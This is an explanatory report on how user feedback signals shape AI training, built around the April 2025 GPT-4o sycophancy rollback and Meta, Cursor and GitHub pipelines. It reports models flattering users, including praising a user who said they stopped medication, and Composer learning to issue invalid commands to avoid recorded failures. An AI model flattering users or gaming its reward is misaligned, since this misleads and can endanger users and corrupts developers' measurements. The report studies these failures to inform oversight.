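# Deciding which user feedback signals may train an AI model

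## Feedback signals and how they shape a model

People's reactions to earlier answers partly shape how AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI behave. A feedback signal is any record of how users react to a model's output that a developer could use to change the model, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or a return visit the next day. The decision this report covers arises when a team inside the company proposes to train the next version of the model on a signal that has not influenced it before. The person or body that must consent is called the approver.

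Approving a feedback signal for training can make the model more useful, because users run into failures that no test set contains. It can also produce a model that flatters people or holds their attention for its own sake. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs ratings to the training of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. To judge a proposal to train on a signal, an approver has to know where in training the signal would be used and how much influence it would have at that point.

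### Post-training, step by step

A language model first learns to predict text. It can then continue a document, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training covers the stages that follow, and OpenAI describes two of them for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

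For some tasks, a program can supply the scores, for example by running tests on code. Most questions people ask an assistant can't be checked this way, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate a response. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the preference data used to train this model a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for something that matters but is hard to measure.

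Those data usually consist of pairs, with one prompt, two responses and a mark on the response that a rater preferred. The reward model gives each response a number r. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 1 means a 73 per cent chance that a rater prefers A. Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' actual choices as well as possible. When a signal is a single mark rather than a comparison, the reward model can estimate the probability of the mark directly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot and labelling a response 1 if the user had left a heart on it and 0 if not. With either method, the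 reward model reproduces whatever the raters favoured, including preferences nobody would write down as a goal.

### Several rewards at once

Developers seldom rely on one reward. OpenAI names correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published behaviour rules and whether users like the answer. In the simplest arrangement the system adds the scores up:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + w3·r3 + …

Each r is the score from one reward, and each w is a reward weight, which sets how much that reward counts toward the total.

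Suppose a user shows the assistant a business plan with a serious error in the cash-flow forecast and asks for an opinion. Answer A points out the error, while Answer B praises the plan and mentions cash flow in passing. The scores below are invented, but the weights come from Han and colleagues, who used 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and then tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

| | Helpfulness (w1 = 0.7) | Safety (w2 = 0.3) | User approval | R without approval | R with w3 = 0.1 | R with w3 = 0.3 |
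|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.83** | **0.85** | 0.89 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.82 | **1.00** |

The order flips once w3 passes about 0.14. At w3 = 0.3, the weights on helpfulness and safety are unchanged, but their combined share of the total weight has fallen from 100 to 77 per cent. The effect of the added reward also depends on how widely its scores vary. A reward that gives nearly every answer the same score changes little even at 0.3, while one with wide gaps between answers can decide the outcome at 0.1. A proposal that states the weight but not the spread of the scores is therefore incomplete.

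Answer B is an example of sycophancy, which means pleasing the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. Some researchers define it more narrowly than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a false belief that the user has revealed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also includes excessive affirmation of the user's actions and self-image, which is hard to check against outside facts.

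Shapira and colleagues show how a small bias in the reward can produce a large bias in behaviour. Reinforcement learning usually penalises drifting too far from the starting model. The optimal solution under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim in 20 per cent of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. The rate of agreement rises to about 40 per cent at β = 2 and about 65 per cent at β = 4. If the starting model almost never agrees with the claim, the rate barely rises, because the multiplied probability is still small.

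Sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the designers wanted to encourage. Reward hacking can also occur without flattery. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they used to discard examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer therefore received no penalty for invalid commands, and it learned to issue them in tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

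### The signals, from explicit to implicit

An explicit signal is a reaction the user gives on purpose. An implicit signal is behaviour the developer interprets as a reaction. Explicit signals are generally scarcer and easier to interpret.

A thumbs rating records a user's judgment of one answer at the time they read it. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Of these, 76 per cent had used the thumbs, and about half of those who had said they did so at least every second time they used ChatGPT. These figures don't represent the public, because the survey targeted people who had given feedback and over three quarters of the sample were under 35. Daily users were also more likely to rate answers than others. The ratings don't record the reason for a judgment or anything that happens later, such as whether the advice worked.

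Emoji reactions are rarer. Han and colleagues report that Meta's users left a heart on about one message in a thousand, mostly in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often to end a chat warmly. Labelling every message without a heart as 0 treats silence as a lack of approval, though a satisfied user may never press the button. The reward model Meta trained on hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals.

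Side-by-side choices record which of two answers a user prefers. Developers control how common these choices are by deciding when to show a second answer. Lambert points out that the preferred answer may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other one. In his example from ChatGPT, the two answers are so similar that a choice between them would carry little information.

Users also give feedback in their own words during a conversation. This falls between explicit and implicit feedback, because they are talking to the model rather than filling in a form. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports such remarks in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one public collection and 485 of the first 1,000 in another. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 conversations turn by turn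 and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, most of it negative. Praise was rare, and some users gave it when a model complied with harmful requests, to encourage it to keep doing so. The language model that Liu and colleagues used to detect feedback found only 36 per cent of it in these conversations.

In coding tools, acceptances and edits take the place of ratings. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject each suggestion it shows. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when p exceeds 25 per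 cent. Acceptance does not show whether the user keeps the code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that a heavy focus on acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which is why the company now also counts the characters that users accept and keep, though kept code can still contain faults that nobody has noticed.

Engagement measures track how much and how often people use a product. One such measure, continued conversation, is whether the user wrote again. It yields a value for every answer but doesn't show why the user replied. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained classifiers on data from Meta's BlenderBot chatbot and used them to pick the best of 20 candidate messages. Picking the message most likely to get a response raised the share of controversial messages from 17 to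 24.5 per cent and of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent, possibly because people respond to provocation. Picking the message most likely to get a joyful response of at least five words cut the share of controversial messages to 8.5 per cent. Both signals are implicit, so an approver can learn little about a signal's risk from that label alone.

Session length sums up the same behaviour over a whole visit, in minutes or messages. It is available for every visit but is ambiguous, because a visit may be short when a good answer came in seconds or long when the user spent an hour correcting a bad one. It is also hard to learn from. Pang and colleagues could not train an effective scorer to predict how many more turns or words a user would write.

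Next-day return records whether someone came back the next day, and retention is the share of users who are still active after a set time. A developer can compute both for every account it can recognise again. Meta counted users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day. In its data, a rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day share of hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of retention, and the same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds. Han and colleagues took this as support for choosing hearts. But retention is difficult to model because it cannot be traced to a particular answer, and it does not measure benefit. In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic answers higher and were more inclined to use the model again, but became less willing to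 apologise or repair the conflict they had asked about.

### Annotators with guidelines and users without

The older source of preference data is annotators paid through a data vendor, and a smaller contract costs about half a million dollars. The annotators follow instructions agreed on by the developer and the vendor, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Users follow no such instructions, so one person may give a thumbs-up because the answer is correct, another to say thanks, and a third to reward the model for dropping a safeguard.

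Price is only one reason developers still want users' signals. Han and colleagues argue that annotators working from guidelines express the researchers' idea of a good answer, which may differ from what everyday users need. At Cursor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that a training environment can imitate a computer well, but the person directing the model is much harder to simulate, and live use removes the need to simulate that person.

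Using paid annotators doesn't eliminate sycophancy either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in existing datasets tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views. With paid annotators, though, the developer can rewrite the guidelines or have one person write the prompt and another rate the answers. Lambert mentions this separation, in connection with sycophancy, as an open question in data collection. It isn't possible with user signals, because the user who receives a flattering answer is also the one who rates it.

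### Collecting, training and releasing

A request to "use the thumbs data" can refer to three different decisions, and consent to one does not carry over to the others.

A product collects feedback when it stores a user's reaction, but the company might only read it. Google PAIR's design guide *Feedback + Control* distinguishes feedback that a team reviews for themes from feedback that goes back into the model as a signal. Even a reward model can be used only for measurement. Meta also used its reward model for hearts to forecast how users would react to new models that it had not optimised for hearts.

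Training means that the signal gets a weight in R and helps to produce a candidate model. No user need ever meet that candidate.

OpenAI describes testing a candidate model before full release with automated evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, safety checks and finally a small A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. A check is launch-blocking if a bad result can stop the release by itself. The A/B test is awkward as a pre-release check because it already exposes some users to the candidate. OpenAI's A/B tests also measure thumbs ratings and usage patterns, so a model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups will tend to look good in them.

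Cursor runs the three steps as one loop that takes about five hours. The company gathers user reactions to Composer, trains on them, runs regression tests and deploys the new version if the results are good. An approver who agrees to training under those conditions is in practice agreeing to a long series of releases.

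## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of training on user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered users, and had published two explanations by 2 May. Reporters for the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal later spoke to people who had worked on the model. The Journal's sources said that in 2024 OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on users' choices.

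### Training on side-by-side choices

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that OpenAI came to rely more on one-click feedback from users and less on professionals' evaluations, and that this shift helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. ChatGPT asked users to choose between side-by-side responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of the results. People involved in the training told the Journal that staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

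Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. They did far better than the company expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors put one question to two models and pick the better answer. OpenAI had placed an anonymous version there before the release. LM Arena collects the same kind of judgment that the model was trained on, so a high score there meant that the model had learned which answers people pick. OpenAI's internal "win rate" came from similar comparisons and had the same limitation. One person who worked on the model said that OpenAI was training it to copy users' preferences in these comparisons, after which "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

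GPT-4o also increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day. OpenAI tracked the increase on internal dashboards, and one person who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump. Engineers therefore kept relying on user signals in the post-training of later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Schechner and colleagues do not report what evidence the warnings were based on, who received them, or whether anyone had the authority to act on them. People inside OpenAI clearly foresaw the risk, but it is unclear whether anyone formally decided to accept it.

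By the summer of 2024, OpenAI treated user preference as enough of a reason to give the public for an update. In its *Model Release Notes* entry for 12 August, the company announced a version of GPT-4o that users "tend to prefer" and admitted that it could not yet explain in detail how the responses differed.

By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had also become one of OpenAI's main measures of ChatGPT (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told them that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. The move was controversial among colleagues who judged their work by how impressive the research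 was.

### The choice of HH

OpenAI's engineers often test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them in a single model. In April 2025 the candidate changes included improvements to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, fresher data, and better use of user feedback, such as the new reward based on thumbs ratings.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers made many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then gave these versions to some users in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

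Before the general release, HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a vibe check. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to it and judged how it came across. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

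In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and it has since called that decision wrong. The wording suggests that the burden of justifying a delay fell on the testers. They had no measurement of sycophancy to present alongside the usage figures.

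### Release and rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's release note mentioned memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. By 26 April, he had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, and promised a fix (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

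Users complained at once. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." People post their most extreme examples, so these reports cannot show how common such answers were, and OpenAI's two explanations give no figure.

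OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. A new system prompt works quickly because it requires no retraining, but the model keeps the tendencies it acquired in training. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which dated from 27 March and which staff called GG. The switch took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback ended about four days after the rollout had finished. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

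Both remedies changed the product. The prompt change altered the model's instructions, and restoring GG changed which model answered. Removing the thumbs reward from the training of future models, or reducing its weight, would have been a separate decision, and OpenAI mentioned no such decision in either of its explanations.

### Where the review failed

OpenAI tested the individual changes separately before its four-part review. The offline evaluations ran the model on prepared sets of questions, without live users.

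| Check | What it covered | Result for the update | Why the problem got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of single changes | Each change to the training by itself | Each change looked beneficial | A test of one change can't reveal the effect of several together |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | Too narrow and too shallow to catch sycophancy |
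| Expert spot checks | How the model behaves in ordinary use | Some testers found it slightly off | OpenAI gave the users' response more weight |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | HH was among the best-scoring candidates | Flattery of a well-meaning user was outside their main focus |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users liked HH and returned more often | No measure distinguished a helpful answer from a flattering one |

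The business-plan example from the previous section helps explain the first row of the table, which is the least intuitive. In that example, the answer that pointed out the cash-flow error earned 0.10 more total reward than the flattering answer. Suppose three changes to the training each reduce that lead by 0.04. Any one of them alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.06, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02.

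If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and the strength of the optimisation, β, is 20, the share of flattering answers is 1 / (1 + e^(20 × lead)). With the same numbers, that share is 12 per cent before the changes, 23 per cent after any one of them, and 60 per cent after all three. The figures are invented, and the effects of real changes need not add up this way. But they show that a single change can nearly double the rate of flattery while looking beneficial on every other measure, so a team would notice only if it counted flattering answers.

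OpenAI had no deployment evaluation to measure sycophancy before launches. This was due more to its priorities than to a lack of knowledge. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and research projects on mirroring the user and on emotional reliance were under way but had not become part of the deployment process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

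A sycophancy test alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but the company mostly used its hallucination and deception evaluations to track overall progress. A sycophancy score used the same way would have given the expert testers a number to cite, but managers could still have launched the model over their objections.

The A/B test was the only formal check with real users, but it counted the same kinds of approval that OpenAI was using in training, so it favoured a model that had learned to win approval. Usage patterns couldn't correct for this because they don't measure whether users benefit. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

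Only the spot checks produced a warning. The testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, and they assessed the answers against it rather than reacting as users being flattered. But they relied on taste and judgment, and there was no agreed threshold at which a concern would stop a release.

### What OpenAI and the Times each explain

OpenAI believes that the changes, including the thumbs reward, together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

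The thumbs reward would have diluted the other rewards, as user approval did in the business-plan example. But OpenAI has not said what the primary reward measured or how much weight the thumbs reward had. It also has not explained how memory or fresher data, which are not rewards, could have weakened a reward.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries focus more on the launch, writing that "performance metrics won out over vibes". Their account is compatible with OpenAI's, because OpenAI describes how the model became sycophantic and they describe why the company released it anyway. In both accounts, test users liked the update, expert reviewers had misgivings, OpenAI sided with the users, and training on user approval was at least part of the cause of the sycophancy.

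OpenAI and the Times's sources differ on how clearly reviewers warned about sycophancy. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Times's sources describe a Slack channel that the Model Behavior team created to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the team talked about the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding. If so, the reporting procedure was at fault as well as the final decision. If the decision-makers knew about the channel, OpenAI's account understates the warning they received.

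The accounts also differ on the cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams met in a "war room" on Monday 28 April, examined what had gone into HH and found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly admits that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The post-mortem of 2 May is more guarded, giving an "early assessment" that each of several changes may have played a part. Franzen (2025), in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, notes that the company does not blame the thumbs data outright.

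### How much the thumbs reward contributed

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of HH's sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without that reward and compare the results, but OpenAI has published no such comparison. It is also uncertain which feedback signal was involved. OpenAI names thumbs ratings, the Journal's sources emphasise side-by-side choices, and the "exchanges that users liked" in the Times could refer to either or both.

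It is also unclear whether the April 2025 update introduced thumbs feedback as a training signal or gave an existing signal a more powerful role. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it ordinarily uses thumbs feedback to teach its models. Three days after the rollback finished, it said it had added the thumbs reward in this update. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use of data that OpenAI had been collecting for a couple of years. Both of OpenAI's statements can be true if thumbs ratings had previously influenced training in another way, such as in the selection of examples, but OpenAI has not said so.

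Some of the behaviour may have come from the system prompt rather than from training. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". The post-mortem mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, put more emphasis on the feedback, saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used signals such as thumbs-up.

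Georgetown Law also lists job losses and departures among OpenAI's safety staff, and a reported cut in the time for safety testing, in the year before the update. This evidence is circumstantial, because no one has shown that a larger team or longer testing would have stopped HH. For anyone designing an approval process, it matters more that the public does not know who authorised the release or what results the update had to achieve. Georgetown Law was still asking both questions in July 2025.

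### The restored version was sycophantic too

GG, the version OpenAI returned to, is the strongest evidence that the thumbs reward did not cause all of the sycophancy. During the rollback weekend, Altman wrote in a post reproduced by BGR that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, that included GG. If the thumbs reward first entered training with the April update, it could explain only the difference between GG and HH, not the sycophancy already present in the March version. Earlier training on side-by-side choices is a plausible cause of the rest, but Schechner and colleagues do not describe how OpenAI trained GG.

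OpenAI told users that they were getting back a version with "more balanced" behaviour. That was probably true compared with HH. But the company had a reason not to roll back further than GG, because the March update had brought improvements in mathematics, science and coding that it did not want to lose. The same model weights held both the improvements and the flattery, so a rollback that removed the flattery would also have removed the improvements.

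GG then stayed in use far longer than HH. The release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o, to its image generation, before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Most of the period Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe falls outside the few days when HH was live. Whether the chatbot caused these crises is disputed, and OpenAI is among those who consider the question open. The cases are now part of a wider legal fight, in which eight US states sued the company in October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

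A company that relies on users to report sycophancy will mostly hear about blatant cases. HH was so effusive that users objected within hours, but GG's sycophancy was less conspicuous, and public complaints did not force its withdrawal.

### What OpenAI promised in May 2025

In the post-mortem, OpenAI undertook to change its process in these ways:

- It would explicitly approve model behaviour for each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would become launch-blocking, even if the evidence was only a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment and the A/B test looked good.
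- In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments, and make sycophancy evaluations part of the deployment process.
- It would develop better evaluations of how closely its models follow the Model Spec.
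- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

The promise about blocking launches directly addresses the error of 25 April. Under that rule, the expert testers' unease could have been enough to stop HH. OpenAI has since cancelled at least one release over a model's behaviour. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the company cancelled that model's release in September 2026.

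But all six promises concern the evaluation, approval or announcement of models. None requires anyone to approve a feedback signal before training begins. They also don't specify who could refuse a signal, what evidence a team must provide, or how much reward weight a signal may have. A team could keep all six promises and still add another reward based on user approval the way OpenAI added the thumbs reward, although the company would be more likely to catch any resulting problems at launch.

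A bad feedback signal is harder to deal with at launch than before training, because its effects are by then mixed with those of every other change, and blocking the model delays whatever else has improved. OpenAI faced a similar trade-off when it chose GG over an older version. If someone had reviewed the thumbs reward before training, they could have rejected it and still let the memory improvements and fresher data go ahead.

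In its first explanation, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This was the closest it came to a promise about signals. The statement leaves open who decides which feedback should count and how the company would measure long-term satisfaction. If return visits are the measure, HH would have done well, since users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to it each day.

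OpenAI later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful in the post-training of future models. Schechner and colleagues do not report how strict this limit is or who can change it. In December 2025, Altman's "code red" memo called for "better use of user signals", but the promises made in May did not establish whose consent that would need.

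## Listing the signals and the routes they take

An approver can only refuse a use of feedback that they know about, so the first task is to draw up a signal register. This is a list of every feedback signal the company uses and every route by which that signal can change what users get from the model. One signal can take several routes. If OpenAI had dropped the thumbs reward from the April 2025 update, thumbs ratings would still have influenced which version it released, through the A/B test.

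### Routes through training

The shortest route makes the signal a reward in reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings and Meta with hearts. Developers usually train a reward model to predict the signal first, but some coding tools use the signal directly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's autocomplete training in which each acceptance or rejection is itself the reward. The editor reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 12 seconds reading a good suggestion, it therefore counts as rejected, and the model is trained not to make it. A register should give such definitions in full, because readers can't infer the time limit from the words "rejected suggestion".

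A signal can also supply preference pairs. Users create these directly when they choose between side-by-side responses, but developers can also build them from conversations in which nobody chose anything. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* presents more than 150,000 pairs drawn from raw speech conversations and used to fine-tune a speech model. An AI system supplied the preference labels, so a register has to record both the users' conversations and the AI system as sources.

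Filtering is a third route. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement. For each prompt taken from user traffic, a model writes several responses, reward models score them, and the pipeline keeps the best one if it passes a threshold. The next version of the model then learns to imitate the kept responses. Two predictors of user behaviour contribute to the ranking by estimating the chance that the user writes again within 10 minutes and the chance of a thumbs-up.

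Meta's team had judged these predictors unfit to serve as direct rewards, for four reasons:

- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can score well by recognising the type of conversation.
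- The predictors react too much to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the latest response.

Filtering by the same predictors leaves these biases in place, but it probably limits the damage because the new model can only imitate responses an existing model has already written. Nie and colleagues credit filtering with preventing over-optimisation, but they also changed the annotation guidelines and the training data mix around the same time, so their results don't isolate the effect of filtering.

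User conversations can shape a model even when nobody scores them, because developers reuse them as training prompts. In one experiment, the Meta team removed all emojis from the reward model's input. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns. How a team picks the prompts also matters, since picking those with the lowest average reward gave the Meta team four times too many role-play and romantic conversations.

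Feedback can also determine the settings of a training run, including the reward weights. Han and colleagues live-tested models with three different weights for hearts and compared how many hearts each received. The team behind Meta's character product used engagement tests to choose other parts of its training process. It switched to a different reinforcement learning method after the new method raised engagement breadth, meaning how regularly people used the characters during a test week, by 1.52 per cent. Using prompts from the newest model's traffic raised engagement depth, meaning how much active users did, by 10.6 per cent compared with using prompts from older versions. A company could make all these choices based on engagement and still truthfully say that no reward in its training measures engagement.

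### Routes that bypass training

User signals can decide which finished model a company releases, as they did when OpenAI picked HH. GitHub describes a purer case in its account of next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes a programmer's next change. During reinforcement learning, a large reasoning model grades the suggestions against written criteria. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and A/B tests the most promising, tracking how often developers accept or hide a suggestion. Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the existing model over the summer of 2025. The one that replaced it in November had an acceptance rate 26.5 per cent higher.

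A predictor of user reactions can serve as a release test, as Meta's reward model for hearts did, but it becomes unreliable once training has pushed a model towards high scores on it. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 of Meta's character model above its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, where the usual range is 50 to 65 per cent. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored version 12 higher in only 43.7 per cent. Engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent in the live test. Meta's team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

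The last route is memory and other forms of personalisation, which change what one person gets from the trained model without changing the model itself. GitHub is exploring suggestions that become bolder or more restrained depending on whether a developer accepts, dismisses or ignores them. An early version of Copilot did something similar. According to Jackson and colleagues' article on Cursor Tab, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot calculated a score from 11 inputs, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent.

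Personalisation is easy to leave off a register because no training run uses it. It can still make a model more sycophantic, as OpenAI found with memory. Tests with an empty memory would miss flattery that builds up as the system learns what one user likes.

### Selection is optimisation

Choosing the candidate with the highest return rate optimises for return rate, even if no training run has used that signal. The effect grows with the number of candidates. If their return rates are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the best of 5 is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 about 1.54.

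*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents the same effect on LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Meta tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 scores should lie about 2 standard deviations above the mean. The paper reports the gain in its own simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Either way, the gain is positive, because the expected maximum of several varying scores is always higher than the expected value of one.

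Part of such a gain is luck. If all the candidates were identical, one would still come out on top, and releasing it would change nothing for users. To find out whether selection changes behaviour, the company needs r, the correlation across candidates between the measured return rate and sycophancy. If the relationship is linear, then

expected rise in sycophancy = r × (expected lead of the chosen candidate in return rate),

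with both in standard deviations. The table applies this to three illustrative values of r.

| r | Best of 5, one release | Best of 10, one release | Best of 10, five releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 3.85 |

Suppose the candidates flatter the user in 20 per cent of test conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. At r = 0.3, choosing the best of 10 raises the expected rate to 20.9 per cent, and five such releases raise it to 24.6 per cent. The drift is hard to spot in a single release, because the chosen model flatters users more often than the average candidate only about two times in three. Over five releases, the chance of a net rise is about 86 per cent.

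The five-release figures assume that each new batch of candidates starts from the last winner and inherits its sycophancy, that the standard deviation and r stay the same, and that the company selects only on return rate. Real candidates are often variants of one recipe, so the standard deviation may be small, which would make the rise in percentage points small too. Noise in the A/B test lowers r. A sycophancy test that removes the worst candidates would counteract the drift, and if r were negative, selection would make the model less sycophantic.

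A company can estimate r by measuring both quantities on its past candidates, but it needs many candidates. An observed correlation of 0.3 across 10 candidates is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. With 100 candidates, the range narrows to between 0.1 and 0.5. Only candidates that reached a live test have a return rate, so collecting 100 could take years.

In the meantime, the company can select less strongly on the metric. If it discards only candidates whose return rate would put them in the bottom tenth, then chooses among the rest on unrelated grounds, the chosen model's expected return rate is about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. The expected rise in sycophancy is about an eighth of what it would be if the company picked the candidate with the highest return rate out of 10. Similarly, a predictor used as a release test selects weakly if it only blocks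 bad models, but strongly if a team keeps producing candidates until one beats the previous score.

### Training on product behaviour in real time

Coding assistants have gone furthest in using behavioural signals. Cursor's method for training Tab needs data from the exact version it is about to improve, so the company must release each version to users before it can train the next one. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

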